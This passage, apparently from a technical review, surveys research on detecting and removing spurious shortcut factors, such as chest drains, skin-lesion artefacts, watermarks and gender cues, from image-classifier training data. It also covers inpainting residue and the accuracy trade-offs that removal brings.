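new score = score − Σ max(α, 0).

If the feeder direction adds 4 points to the hummingbird score, SpuFix removes those 4 points, but if the direction lowers the score by 4, SpuFix doesn't change the score.

To test this, the researchers collected 75 photographs of each of 100 factors without the object. They used AUC to measure how well a classifier's score separated these photographs from real pictures of the class. In the network used for the search, SpuFix raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. In VOLO-D5, a much more accurate network, the AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.907 with no loss of accuracy. Even after SpuFix, therefore, both networks relied to some extent on factors the researchers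 had already identified.

The new search was also incomplete, because it used stricter criteria than the earlier one and looked at only ten directions per class. The earlier search, which used Singla and Feizi's method, had missed the bird feeder, the graffiti on freight cars and the plants around koalas. Any factor that both searches missed would remain in a dataset cleaned using their lists.

### Removing one patch at a time

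*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for detecting shortcuts in individual photographs. The method uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts each image into square patches, 196 in this case, and processes them as a sequence. The network still works if a patch is missing, so the researchers can remove one rather than black it out, which avoids the problem that a network may react to the black square itself.

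The influence of patch k is the drop in the network's confidence when that patch is missing:

z_k = confidence with all patches − confidence without patch k.

The researchers compare the most influential patch outside the annotators' box around the object with the most influential patch inside it. If leaving out part of a watermark lowers the network's confidence by 0.12, and leaving out any patch of the object lowers it by at most 0.06, the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 suggests that the network is relying on something other than the object.

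*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* reports results for 26,317 ImageNet photographs that three networks of the same design all classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for a network trained on labels in the usual way and 0.35 for DINO, which learned its features without labels. Some of the photographs with high ratios had watermarks, like the tag on the horse pictures. For all three networks, the classes with the highest ratios were ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars. A ball may fill only one patch, so the network has to identify it from the rest of the scene.

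A high ratio doesn't always mean that there is a shortcut. In one picture of a rapeseed field, the annotators had boxed only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counted as background. The researchers also had no list of known shortcuts to check their ratios against. The method cannot detect a factor inside the box, such as ink on a mole. It probably also underrates factors that cover a large area, because if a lake fills a hundred patches, leaving one out still leaves ninety-nine.

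### Factors with no location

Masks cannot isolate diffuse factors such as scanner noise or a colour cast, and it can be hard to tell whether a suspected factor is diffuse or localised. In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues looked for signs of both kinds inside MedCLIP, the model trained on X-rays and medical text. They kept its image network fixed and attached 17 small classifiers, or "probes", at successive depths. Each probe used the features at its depth to detect a disease, and the researchers measured its confidence by how far its probabilities were from 0.5.

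The researchers compared the results with the earlier finding that shortcuts based on noise emerge in a network's early layers, while shortcuts based on small shapes emerge in later layers.

In the test on pneumothorax and chest drains, confidence stayed low through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks and then rose, as expected for a localised shortcut. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because confidence rose most for patients with a pneumothorax, whether or not they had a drain. The same would happen if the network recognised the disease itself in its later blocks.

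Pedersen and colleagues also used PadChest, a Spanish collection with images from two makes of scanner. They found no sign of a shortcut when the task was to detect an enlarged heart. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped at the third block, which would fit scanner noise. However, the test set contained only four pneumothorax cases from one of the scanners, and that scanner's images also carry a letter "R" in the corner. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell whether the shortcut is diffuse or localised.

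Someone editing the images would need to know which cue the network uses. Painting over the "R" changes only a few pixels in a corner, so it won't help if the network identifies the scanner by its noise.

### Factors on top of the core feature

Locating a factor exactly doesn't help much if it covers what the classifier is meant to identify. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, make this objection to removal in skin photographs, where doctors often mark a suspicious mole with ink or lay a ruler beside it. A ruler on healthy skin can be cut out, but a mask that covers ink on a mole also covers the mole underneath, and inpainting would have to invent that part of the mole.

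Cropping out the ink has worked in one study, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that an experienced dermatologist must do it to avoid losing important information. Keeping only the lesion is no easier, because ink and hair often cause errors in the networks that outline lesions. It also removes the surrounding skin, which may help with the diagnosis. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also mention a proposal that dermatologists stop using ink and rulers. This would keep both out of new photographs, but they consider it unrealistic and think it might make the dermatologists' work worse.

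The researchers left the images unchanged and used remedies during training, including gradient reversal. These remedies need no masks, but they still had to label the rulers entirely by hand. For the ink, they could search by colour and then check the results by eye.

### The work of drawing masks

A set of masks from November 2026 gives an idea of the labour that removal requires. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, examined the 25,331 skin photographs of ISIC 2019, a public collection for training skin-cancer classifiers. The table shows what they found and how they marked it:

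| Artefact | Images | Share of the collection | How the masks were made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignetting (dark corners or a black circular frame) | 9,187 | 36.3% | By hand |
| Rulers | 3,445 | 13.6% | By a network, with corrections by hand |
| Ink | 621 | 2.5% | By hand |

To make the ink masks, an annotator laid a half-transparent black layer over each marked photograph in an image editor and traced the ink in bright green. For vignetting, the annotator moved and resized a black circle until it covered exactly the unaffected part of the picture. Three reviewers then checked the ink masks, and two checked the vignetting masks and corrected circles that were too tight or too loose.

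A segmentation network called ChimeraNet made the first version of the masks for hair and rulers. On another collection of skin photographs, it labelled 98.23% of pixels correctly, but most pixels show neither hair nor a ruler, so a network that marked nothing would also score well. The stricter Jaccard index divides the area shared by the network's mask and the true mask by the total area that either covers. ChimeraNet scored 0.65, which corresponds to about 79% on the Dice scale. This is close to the 77.8% for the devices in children's X-rays, where missed parts of thin wires left visible traces.

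Other researchers have labelled skin photographs for seven kinds of artefact, but an editor can't tell from a label such as "ruler" which pixels to change. The new masks mark those pixels but don't supply replacements, and where hair crosses a mole, the camera never recorded the detail beneath it. The masks also don't cover differences in lighting and colour saturation between instruments, which Wegley and colleagues list as another problem.

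Wegley and colleagues did not test whether the masks improve a classifier, so it is unclear whether this work is worthwhile. It is also unclear whether ink, for example, appears in enough images to matter, which depends partly on how closely it is linked to the diagnosis.

### Chest drains and missing labels

The chest drain is one of the best-documented shortcut factors in medical imaging, and pneumothorax detectors can have a much lower AUC on patients without one. Developers know what a drain looks like and roughly where to find it, but the main public collections do not record which patients have one. Their labels come from software that searches radiologists' reports for the names of diseases, not treatments such as drains.

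In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) tried to fill this gap cheaply. Two of the researchers, who had no medical training, studied guidelines, then looked for drains in 3,709 pneumothorax images from the collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had used. They kept the 3,543 labels that both were certain about. The best detector trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.92 on their own test labels and 0.90 on a radiologist's labels that they had set aside until the end. Spotting a tube is evidently easier than diagnosing a disease, but the two had put considerable effort into learning the task, and Cheplygina and colleagues warn that paid online workers might not do as well.

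All of these labels were for patients with a pneumothorax, so later researchers used a detector trained on the labels to find drains in the other patients' images. This detector was the automatic labeller that had missed a drain in three of the five images Pedersen and colleagues inspected. They had picked those images out for a closer look, so the true error rate may be much lower. But a detector trained only on patients with collapsed lungs may well do worse on other patients.

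Even a good detector makes many mistakes when drains are rare. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 images show a drain, and that a detector finds 90% of the drains but also flags 10% of the other images. It will flag 450 images with a drain and 950 without one, so an editor who relied on it would mostly edit images without a drain. The 50 drains it missed would stay in the training set.

Researchers have found other ways to get labels. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) starts with a different collection of X-rays, whose written reports are available. Radiologists helped list terms such as "chest tube" and "pigtail catheter", and software searched the reports for them. A network trained on the matching X-rays then labelled the original collection.

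Kina and Petersen trained a drain detector for CheXpert that had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They did not trust it on doubtful cases, so they kept only images that scored below the 10th percentile or above the 90th percentile of their validation images. If scores were distributed similarly in the other images, this discarded about 80% of them. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a developer cleaning a whole collection must still decide what to do with the doubtful images.

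Software agents can now do much of the technical work. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) let doctors tell a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, in plain language, what classifier they wanted. One doctor warned that a pneumothorax classifier might rely on drains. The agent found that the training images had no drain labels and proposed training a drain detector on the labels from Cheplygina and colleagues. In its test set, the detector found every drain and classified 97.1% of the images correctly.

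The agent used the predicted labels to balance the training data and apply gradient reversal, among other changes, without editing the images. The correlation between drains and the classifier's predictions, after allowing for the true diagnosis, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. On images without drains from a Japanese hospital, the AUC rose from 0.701 to 0.898. These gains are large, but the process began with a doctor who already knew about the drain. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even experienced clinicians may find it hard to recognise other shortcuts, such as differences between institutions.

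### Deleting a factor with many traces

A drain is a single object, but other factors, such as a person's gender, leave traces all over a picture, so deleting one trace leaves the rest. Researchers who want image classifiers to treat men and women alike have often tried to hide gender, for instance by blacking out the people. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested how well such deletions work.

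They trained a network to tell whether a photograph showed a person labelled "male" or "female". They then deleted something from every training and test image and trained the network again. If a deletion removed every trace of gender that the network could use, its AUC would fall to 50%. The labels came from words such as "man" and "girl" in the captions of COCO, the collection of everyday scenes. The table gives the results for COCO:

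| What remains in the image | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 93.4% |
| The person, on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person blacked out along their outline | 79.6% |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with the person covered by a black rectangle | 70.8% |
| Only the positions of the person's joints | 64.8% |
| A white rectangle in place of the person, on black | 58.0% |
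| Only three numbers: the average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Blacking out a person along their outline leaves a hole that still shows details such as hair length and clothing, just as a drain-shaped hole in an X-ray would still reveal the drain. Covering the person with a rectangle hides the outline and lowers the AUC by almost 9 points. Even then, the network did far better than guessing. The people labelled female took up more of the picture on average (18%, against 13%), so the size of the rectangle is itself a clue. The background also holds clues, such as the grassy sports fields behind many of the men, which probably explain why the average colour carries some information.

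The results were similar when the data contained equal numbers of men and women. They also held to some extent on another large collection, OpenImages, where a network trained on COCO had an AUC of 60.7% with the person covered by a rectangle.

The objects in a scene also helped distinguish men from women. A simple classifier given only a list of which of COCO's 80 kinds of object were present reached an AUC of 75.4%. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair dryers with women. With 30 kinds of object chosen at random, the AUC was still 66.8%, and with 10 it was 58.0%.

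Shrinking the images to 28 by 28 pixels and removing the colour did nearly hide gender, reducing the AUC to 51.9%. But shapes mean little at that size, so a classifier would also have trouble recognising objects.

### Why weak cues add up

An invented example shows why deleting most of the traces may not be enough. Suppose that an image contains 25 separate cues to a two-way label. Each cue agrees with the label 60% of the time, and within each class the cues are independent of one another. A classifier that goes with the majority is right whenever at least 13 of the 25 cues are right. The probability of this is

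Σ C(25, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 13 to 25,

which is about 85%. The table shows what happens as an editor deletes cues:

| Cues deleted | Cues left | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 85% |
| 10 | 15 | 79% |
| 16 | 9 | 73% |
| 20 | 5 | 68% |
| 24 | 1 | 60% |

Deleting 16 of the cues, almost two thirds, removes only about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Each cue alone is barely more accurate than guessing, so no single cue looks worth deleting.

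The example depends on the cues being independent. If all 25 came from the same source, such as the sports field, they would always agree, so the majority would be right only 60% of the time, and replacing the field would remove every cue at once. Real photographs are somewhere in between. Grass, a ball and a running pose often occur together, but a handbag and the size of the person in the picture are less closely related.

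### Whether remaining traces matter

Meister and colleagues also examined a method that trains one network to black out pixels so that a second network can no longer recognise gender. Of the pixels it removed, 23.2% belonged to people and 76.8% to the rest of the scene. On average, it blacked out about a fifth of the background, including parts of objects that people were using, such as the horses they were riding. A classifier might need those pixels to recognise the objects.

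People cover a fairly small part of most pictures, so pixels removed at random would probably have come from the background even more often than 76.8% of the time. The figure therefore does not mean that the method preferred the background, but the removal still damaged the scene.

Meister and colleagues conclude that removing gender cues from image collections is largely infeasible, because some of those cues may be needed to recognise objects. They recommend using methods that explicitly account for gender and reporting test results separately for each group.

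A good objection, which the researchers partly make themselves, is that being able to predict a factor from an image doesn't show that the factor harms the task. They trained their network to identify gender, but a network trained to recognise bicycles would use a picture's average colour only if that helped it recognise bicycles. Similarly, the source tag on the horse photographs misled only one of the two classifiers. However, if a network does use gender, deleting the obvious traces of it may make the network rely more on those that remain.

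The test is also stricter than ideal removal, which allows whatever the core features reveal about the factor. If the task is to recognise skateboards, the skateboard has to stay, and because more men than women appear with skateboards in COCO, its presence will always help predict gender. Some of the 70.8% must come from objects like this. A fairer test would use only pictures that contain a skateboard, cover the people, and see whether a network can still tell the men from the women. Poses, colours and backgrounds might well still reveal gender, but the AUC would measure only the traces that an editor could delete without touching the skateboard.

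## Whether a model trained on cleaned images ignores the factor

Suppose an editor deletes every trace of chest drains from a set of training X-rays. A classifier trained on them cannot learn that drains are associated with collapsed lungs. But many new patients will have drains, so their X-rays will contain something that was absent from the training images.

Cleaning the training images can stop a model from learning a correlation between the factor and a class, but it does not ensure that the model's answer stays the same when the factor appears in a new image. To ensure this, the developer must either clean every new image in the same way or train on images that show the factor in every class.

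### Coloured patches in skin photographs

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) tested both outcomes on photographs from the public ISIC archive. An elliptical coloured patch, used to calibrate colours, appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant images.

The researchers started with VGG16, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs. They froze the layers that compute features and trained only the final layers to separate malignant lesions from benign ones.

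To remove the patches, they reused masks from earlier research, made by an algorithm that detected colours unlike average skin. Some of these masks did not cover the whole patch. An inpainting network fills a hole based on the pixels around it, so leftover patch pixels could lead it to recreate the patch. The researchers therefore widened every mask by about four pixels on each side. They also took an inpainting network that had learned to fill holes in celebrity portraits and trained it further on skin photographs without patches, so that it would fill the holes only with skin.

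They then trained a second classifier of the same design on the cleaned images. To test both classifiers, they painted patches out of benign test images and pasted patches into malignant ones:

| Test images | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, unedited | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| All, unedited | Specificity | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Benign with a patch, unedited | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
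| Benign with the patch painted out | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, before insertion | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, with a patch inserted | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Retraining hardly changed overall performance. Judging by the figures for all test images, accuracy was about 77% before and 79% after, although the retrained classifier missed slightly more malignant lesions.

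The original classifier clearly used the patches. Without them, it called 21% of those benign lesions malignant. The retrained classifier made almost no such mistakes, but it missed almost half of the cancers when a patch appeared beside a malignant lesion. The test on benign lesions alone would not have revealed this failure. The patch lowered the predicted probability of cancer in 93.4% of the images, by about 0.2 on average, which is less than half its effect on the original classifier.

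The two tests disagree partly because the retrained classifier already gave most of the benign images a very low probability of cancer, so a patch could not lower it much further. A developer therefore needs to test the factor's effect on images from the class it never appeared with in training.

Nauta and colleagues checked whether the inserted patches had lowered the predicted probability only by hiding important tissue. They had already discarded the images in which a patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492, and using all 492 made no significant difference. When they covered the same areas with inpainted skin instead, the large drops in probability did not occur, so the patches themselves were responsible.

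### Why a model reacts to something it never saw

Nauta and colleagues suggest that the retrained classifier's predictions were unreliable because the patch had become unfamiliar to it. This is plausible, but it does not explain why nearly all the predictions moved towards "benign". Leftover patch pixels could explain that shift, because only benign training images would contain them. The researchers do not report how many of these pixels remained after they widened the masks.

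A simple model shows why deleting a factor may leave a reaction to it in place. Suppose a classifier computes

score = w₁·lesion + w₂·patch + b,

where "patch" is 1 if the image has a patch and 0 otherwise, and converts the score to a probability p of cancer. With the usual loss, each training image changes w₂ in proportion to

(p − y)·patch,

where y is 1 for malignant and 0 for benign. If no training image has a patch, this is always zero, and w₂ keeps whatever value it had at the start. Suppose that value is −2 and a malignant lesion scores 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. Adding a patch lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 27%. If half the images in each class had patches, a weight of −2 would cause errors, and training would push it towards zero. A penalty on large weights would also shrink it, even without any patches.

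Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use this argument to explain why a network can keep shortcuts from its first training after further training on clean data. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats using photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then trained it further on photographs without people. The network still reacted strongly to people, whether they retrained only the last layer or the whole network.

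Shortcuts learned in ordinary pretraining also persisted through further training. A yellow circle makes networks trained on ImageNet more likely to predict "tennis ball". Such networks still reacted to a yellow circle after further training on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

Salman and colleagues also planted a yellow square in some of the dog pictures used for the first training. Showing the square equally often in every class during the second training removed the model's reaction to it, but only if all layers could change. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), however, reports that changing the data used in the second training can overcome bias from the first, often with little loss of performance.

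The frozen layers of VGG16 may have made it harder for Nauta and colleagues to remove the network's reaction to patches. But pretraining on everyday photographs taught the network nothing about moles, so it does not explain why patches shifted its predictions towards "benign".

A network can react to an unfamiliar factor even without pretraining. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) studied the dark corners that a round lens leaves in skin photographs. The researchers trained a network from scratch on 5,512 images without dark corners, half of them melanomas, so it could not have learned any link between dark corners and the diagnosis. When tested on images with large dark corners, it classified almost every lesion as a melanoma and got only about 1% of the non-melanomas right. With small corners, it got 32% of them right. The researchers point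 out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so a dark border may look like part of one.

The network's accuracy was 82% on held-out images without dark corners but only 59% on images with small ones. Painting out the small corners did not improve accuracy on the second set, so the two sets must differ in other ways too.

### Cleaning new images as well

If the developer also removes the factor from new images, the model never has to deal with it. Pewton and colleagues tried this by filling the dark corners with two classical inpainting methods, Telea and Navier–Stokes. They also tried adding artificial corners to the training images of both classes, either with a hard black edge or with a realistic soft one. The table shows some of the results for large corners:

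| Training images | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corners | Unedited | 0.99 | 0.01 | 51% |
| No corners | Inpainted (Telea) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Soft corners added | Unedited | 0.39 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Hard corners added | Unedited | 0.96 | 0.13 | 55% |
| Hard corners added | Inpainted (Navier–Stokes) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 65% |

Inpainting the test images stopped the network from classifying nearly every lesion as melanoma, but also made it miss more melanomas. The best combination was right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

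Cleaning new images can do more harm than the factor itself if the editor changes core features. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to remove labels and markers from 200 X-rays of children's hands. The average error of a set of networks that estimated bone age rose from 6.26 months on the original images to 30.11 months on the edited ones.

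The image generator had also altered the hands. In some pictures it closed the growth plates, the gaps near the ends of children's bones that disappear as they mature, and the networks overestimated age by 28 months on average. Correcting for this overestimate still left an error of 19.55 months. The researchers had prompted the generator to preserve the anatomy, but their mask let it change the whole picture. The networks had also trained only on unedited X-rays, so some of the error may come from the mismatch between training and edited images. A developer cleaning new images should therefore confine the edit to the factor and put the training images through the same process.

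### When inpainting becomes the new shortcut

Editing can also recreate the correlation that it was meant to remove. Nauta and colleagues inpainted only the images that had patches, and all of those were benign. The counts for the whole archive are therefore the same before and after cleaning:

| Image | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Patch before cleaning, inpainted skin afterwards | 8,973 | 0 |
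| Neither | 10,325 | 2,506 |

A network that can recognise inpainted skin could label all 8,973 images correctly without using the lesion. The traces of inpainting are residue, like the silhouettes that still revealed a deleted person's gender, but people may not be able to see them.

Residue would also make cleaning new images ineffective. If a doctor photographed a malignant lesion beside a patch, painting out the patch would leave the mark that the model had learned to associate with benign lesions.

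Nauta and colleagues tested for this problem by inpainting random ellipses in test images that had no patches. Most predictions changed little. Many of the largest changes occurred where the inpainting covered part of the lesion, and the original classifier showed a similar pattern. They concluded that the retrained classifier had not developed a strong bias.

Their figures do not rule out a weak inpainting shortcut. Random inpainting lowered the original classifier's sensitivity from 0.902 to 0.870 and the retrained classifier's from 0.868 to 0.793. Among the 492 malignant test images, that is about 16 more missed cancers for the original classifier and 37 more for the retrained one. Inpainting also raised specificity about twice as much for the retrained classifier as for the original. Both differences would be expected if the retrained classifier had begun to treat inpainting as a sign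 of a benign lesion, but they could also arise if more of its predictions lay close to the threshold.

The specificity of 0.993 on benign images with inpainted patches does not settle whether the classifier ignores the patches, because a classifier that treated inpainting as a sign that an image is benign would also do well on those images. Only the final layers of Nauta and colleagues' classifier were trainable, and they warn that a more sophisticated classifier might learn to recognise inpainting.

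### How easily networks recognise inpainting

Research on detecting manipulated photographs suggests that a model could learn to recognise images that have been cleaned by inpainting. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, trained networks to tell original photographs from inpainted ones. Two of the networks were right 98.4% and 95.2% of the time, even though half the masks covered no more than about 4% of the picture.

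Most of the evidence lay outside the mask. The researchers had used latent diffusion models, which compress the whole image, edit the compressed version and expand it again. The process weakens the camera's fine sensor noise across the whole picture. One existing detector flagged 91% of real photographs as fake after they had been compressed and expanded without being edited. *DinoLizer* (2025) describes the same traces outside the mask and trains its detector to distinguish them from inpainted regions.

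An editor can remove these traces by copying back the original pixels outside the mask, as FastDiME does when it erases pacemakers. When Nebioglu and colleagues did this for both training and test images, the two networks' accuracy fell to 75.3% and 67.2%. Both figures are still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the filled region itself reveals the edit in many images.

Inpainting has been much harder to detect in other work. In *End4*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained five existing detectors on inpainted photographs. Four were right only about half the time, and the fifth was right between 66% and 74% of the time. A detector designed for the task reached 87–90%, even on mask shapes absent from its training data. The researchers shrank the images before detection, which may have erased some of the fine traces that Nebioglu and colleagues found.

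If every inpainted training image is benign, ordinary training rewards a skin-cancer classifier for detecting inpainting, even though its task differs from that of these detectors. The nearly unbiased result of Nauta and colleagues therefore offers only limited reassurance to developers who use latent diffusion and train every layer of a modern network.

Inpainting models can learn shortcuts of their own. *PCaPaint* (Lippenszky, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) describes one in a model that paints artificial tumours into prostate scans. During training, the model receives a noisy version of a real scan and a copy in which grey covers the tumour. It has to predict the noise, and it can do this fairly well by subtracting the grey-filled copy from the noisy scan. The result is exactly right outside the tumour and wrong only in the small region inside it. After 200,000 training steps, an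 earlier method still reproduced the grey area instead of painting a tumour.

Lippenszky and colleagues fill the region with random noise instead. Copying then becomes more costly, because it increases the expected loss by

κ·σ²·n,

where σ² is the variance of the fill, n the average number of masked points and κ a positive constant set by the noise schedule. With this change alone, the earlier method's tumours came closer to the real ones in all three types of scan. PCaPaint adds tumours and does not remove shortcut factors, so it is only indirect evidence about residue. But an inpainter that failed in the same way while removing a drain would leave a drain-shaped grey hole, which an inspector could easily see.

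### Spreading the edit across classes

Nauta and colleagues suggest controlling for residue by adding randomly inpainted images to the training set. To break the link between inpainting and class completely, inpainting has to be equally common in both classes. In their archive, this would mean inpainting a region in 46% of the malignant images, or about 1,165. Benign images would then make up 88.5% of the inpainted images, the same share as in the whole archive.

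Inpainting images at random, regardless of class, would still leave inpainting more common in benign images. If the developer inpainted half of all the images that never had a patch, 73% of the benign images and 50% of the malignant ones would contain inpainting. The random regions should also match the regions where patches were removed in size, shape and position, and be filled with the same tool. Otherwise, the network could learn to tell the two kinds of edit apart. Even a perfect control only makes the inpainting uninformative, and the model may still react when a real patch appears.

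Generated images need similar care. In the earlier example, adding 900 pictures to each rare group balanced the 2,000 bird pictures. If all the added pictures are generated, 95% of the real pictures with water still show waterbirds, but all the generated pictures with water show landbirds. A network that can recognise generated pictures could predict the bird that matches the background in real pictures and the other bird in generated ones. It would be right 97% of the time, compared with 92% for the bird rule.

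Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that adding generated images to a dataset with a spurious correlation always leaves some link between the label and the combination of factor and image source. To keep the two kinds of image separate, they train first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real ones. On a set of animal photographs, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.6% across several strengths of correlation, compared with 59.5% when they mixed real and generated images to balance the groups.

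Another option is to penalise the model for relying on edited pixels. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, add an explanation penalty of the kind described earlier, but the mask requires no extra labour because it comes from the editing process. For images edited by a generative model, they compare each picture before and after the edit and mark the pixels that changed most. This mask would probably miss the faint changes that latent diffusion makes to the rest of the picture.

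A matched edit is also useful in testing. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, wanted to know whether models that answer questions about medical images actually use the lesion. They erased each lesion by inpainting and, in a second copy, used the same tool to fill a region of the same shape elsewhere. They then calculated

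share of erased images answered "absent" − share of control images answered "absent",

counting a request to refer the case as "absent". A model that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing does so for both copies and scores 0. Nine commercial models scored between 0.269 and 0.470. A small model that the researchers had trained on such edited images scored 0.758.

They then tested the small model on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos. Each pair came from one patient and showed the bowel with and without a polyp. The model scored only 0.243, no better than before it was trained on edited images.

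## What removal costs in accuracy and whom it affects

Removing a shortcut factor often lowers a classifier's accuracy, but the developer may have wanted that drop. In the earlier example of 2,000 bird pictures, deleting the backgrounds lowers accuracy by three points on test pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, but raises accuracy in the worst group from 0% to 92%.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured both effects on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The training images came from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and the new scenes were a factory, a city and woodland. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with everything outside a square around the vehicle set to zero, and on images with the square itself set to zero:

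| What the network saw | Accuracy on held-out images of the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Deleting the background lowered accuracy by 2.1 points where the background still predicted the vehicle and raised it by 8 points where it did not. A developer who tested only on the training scenes would have seen only the loss. The square was the same size in every image, so the vehicle's size could not be inferred from it. The network given only the vehicle was still wrong on more than two thirds of the images from new scenes, so the background was only part of the problem.

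Other drops in accuracy are real costs. Stanford AI Lab separates three causes and suggests a different remedy for each:

| Cause of the drop | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The core features are noisy or incomplete | Collect better images, for example at a higher resolution |
| The edit damages the core features | Edit more accurately |
| The training data are too few or too uniform | Collect more varied data, or use unlabelled images |

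### Core features that are too weak alone

When a photograph is too blurred to show what kind of bird it contains, the lake behind the bird is useful evidence, and more training pictures will not make up for losing it. Bersch and colleagues found that models lost about 12–16 points of accuracy when objects stood on plain or noisy backgrounds instead of natural ones. In skin photographs, redness and pigment around a lesion can help with the diagnosis, according to *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026).

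Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, worked out who loses in this situation. They studied linear regression with unlimited data, where the model sees the core features only through random noise. An invented example illustrates their result. Suppose a model estimates how far a lung has collapsed, on a scale where patients with a chest drain average 3 and patients without one average 1. The two groups are equally large, the true values have a variance of 1 within each group, and the blurred X-ray adds noise with a variance of 2. The best linear estimates then behave as follows:

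| | Model without the drain | Model with the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, patients with a drain | 0.5 too low | 0 |
| Average error, patients without a drain | 0.5 too high | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Average estimate when the true value is 2 | 2.00 | 2.67 with a drain, 1.33 without |

A model that uses the drain gets each group's average right but gives different estimates to two patients with equally collapsed lungs. Deleting the drain removes this unequal treatment but increases the overall error. The model then pulls every estimate towards the overall average of 2, so it underestimates the group with the more serious condition.

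The size of the effect depends on how much the groups differ. In tests on real records, noise widened the gap between groups in data on school students and on crime in US communities. It did not widen the gap in data on law students, where the two groups had similar averages and variances.

### Edits that damage the core features

A poor edit can erase part of the object or change it into something else while the label stays the same. In X-rays of children in intensive care, Li and colleagues sometimes found faulty reconstructions where several devices overlapped inside the lungs, the area a doctor most needs to see.

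Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates how many such mistakes training can tolerate. The edits in that paper neutralise a shortcut by replacing it at random, for example with another background, instead of deleting it, but a deletion can damage the object in the same way. Suppose that the bird's appearance points to the right class in 92% of pictures and a watermark does so in 90%, and that an editor has neutralised the background. If a share δ of the edits turns the bird into one of the other class, its appearance agrees with the label in only

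0.92(1 − δ) + 0.08δ = 0.92 − 0.84δ

of the training pictures. Once δ exceeds about 2.4%, the watermark is the more reliable cue, and the classifier follows it whenever the two disagree. If the editor has also neutralised the watermark, the classifier can tolerate bad edits in up to half of the pictures.

Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with watermarks. Worst-group accuracy was 93.4% when the edits neutralised only the background, but fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also pasted in a bird of the wrong class.

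Hiding a factor completely can destroy core information even if every edit is precise. Suppose that 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung, and that nobody can tell from the edited X-rays who had a drain. A classifier must then flag the same share of patients in both groups. If it flags 50%, it is wrong about at least 25% of each group. Any other share lowers the minimum error for one group and raises it for the other. Zhao and Gordon prove a general version of this limit in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) explains that at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference between the groups' disease rates.

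*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) considers a stricter requirement: the drain must be hidden both among all patients and within each class, diseased and healthy. If the disease rate differs between patients with and without a drain, features that meet this requirement contain no information about the disease. In the example, 75% of patients with a drain are diseased, compared with 25% of those without one. If diseased patients look the same in both groups, and healthy patients do too, the groups can look alike overall only if diseased and healthy patients look alike. Partly hiding the drain can preserve some information about the disease, but the trade-off gets worse as the disease rates move apart. Hiding the drain only within each class, as ideal removal requires, avoids both limits.

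### How deletion changes what the model learns

Accuracy can fall even when the core features determine the label exactly and the deletion leaves them intact. Khani and Liang prove this in their later paper, *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They use linear regression without noise. The core features z determine both the target and the shortcut:

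y = θ·z and s = β·z,

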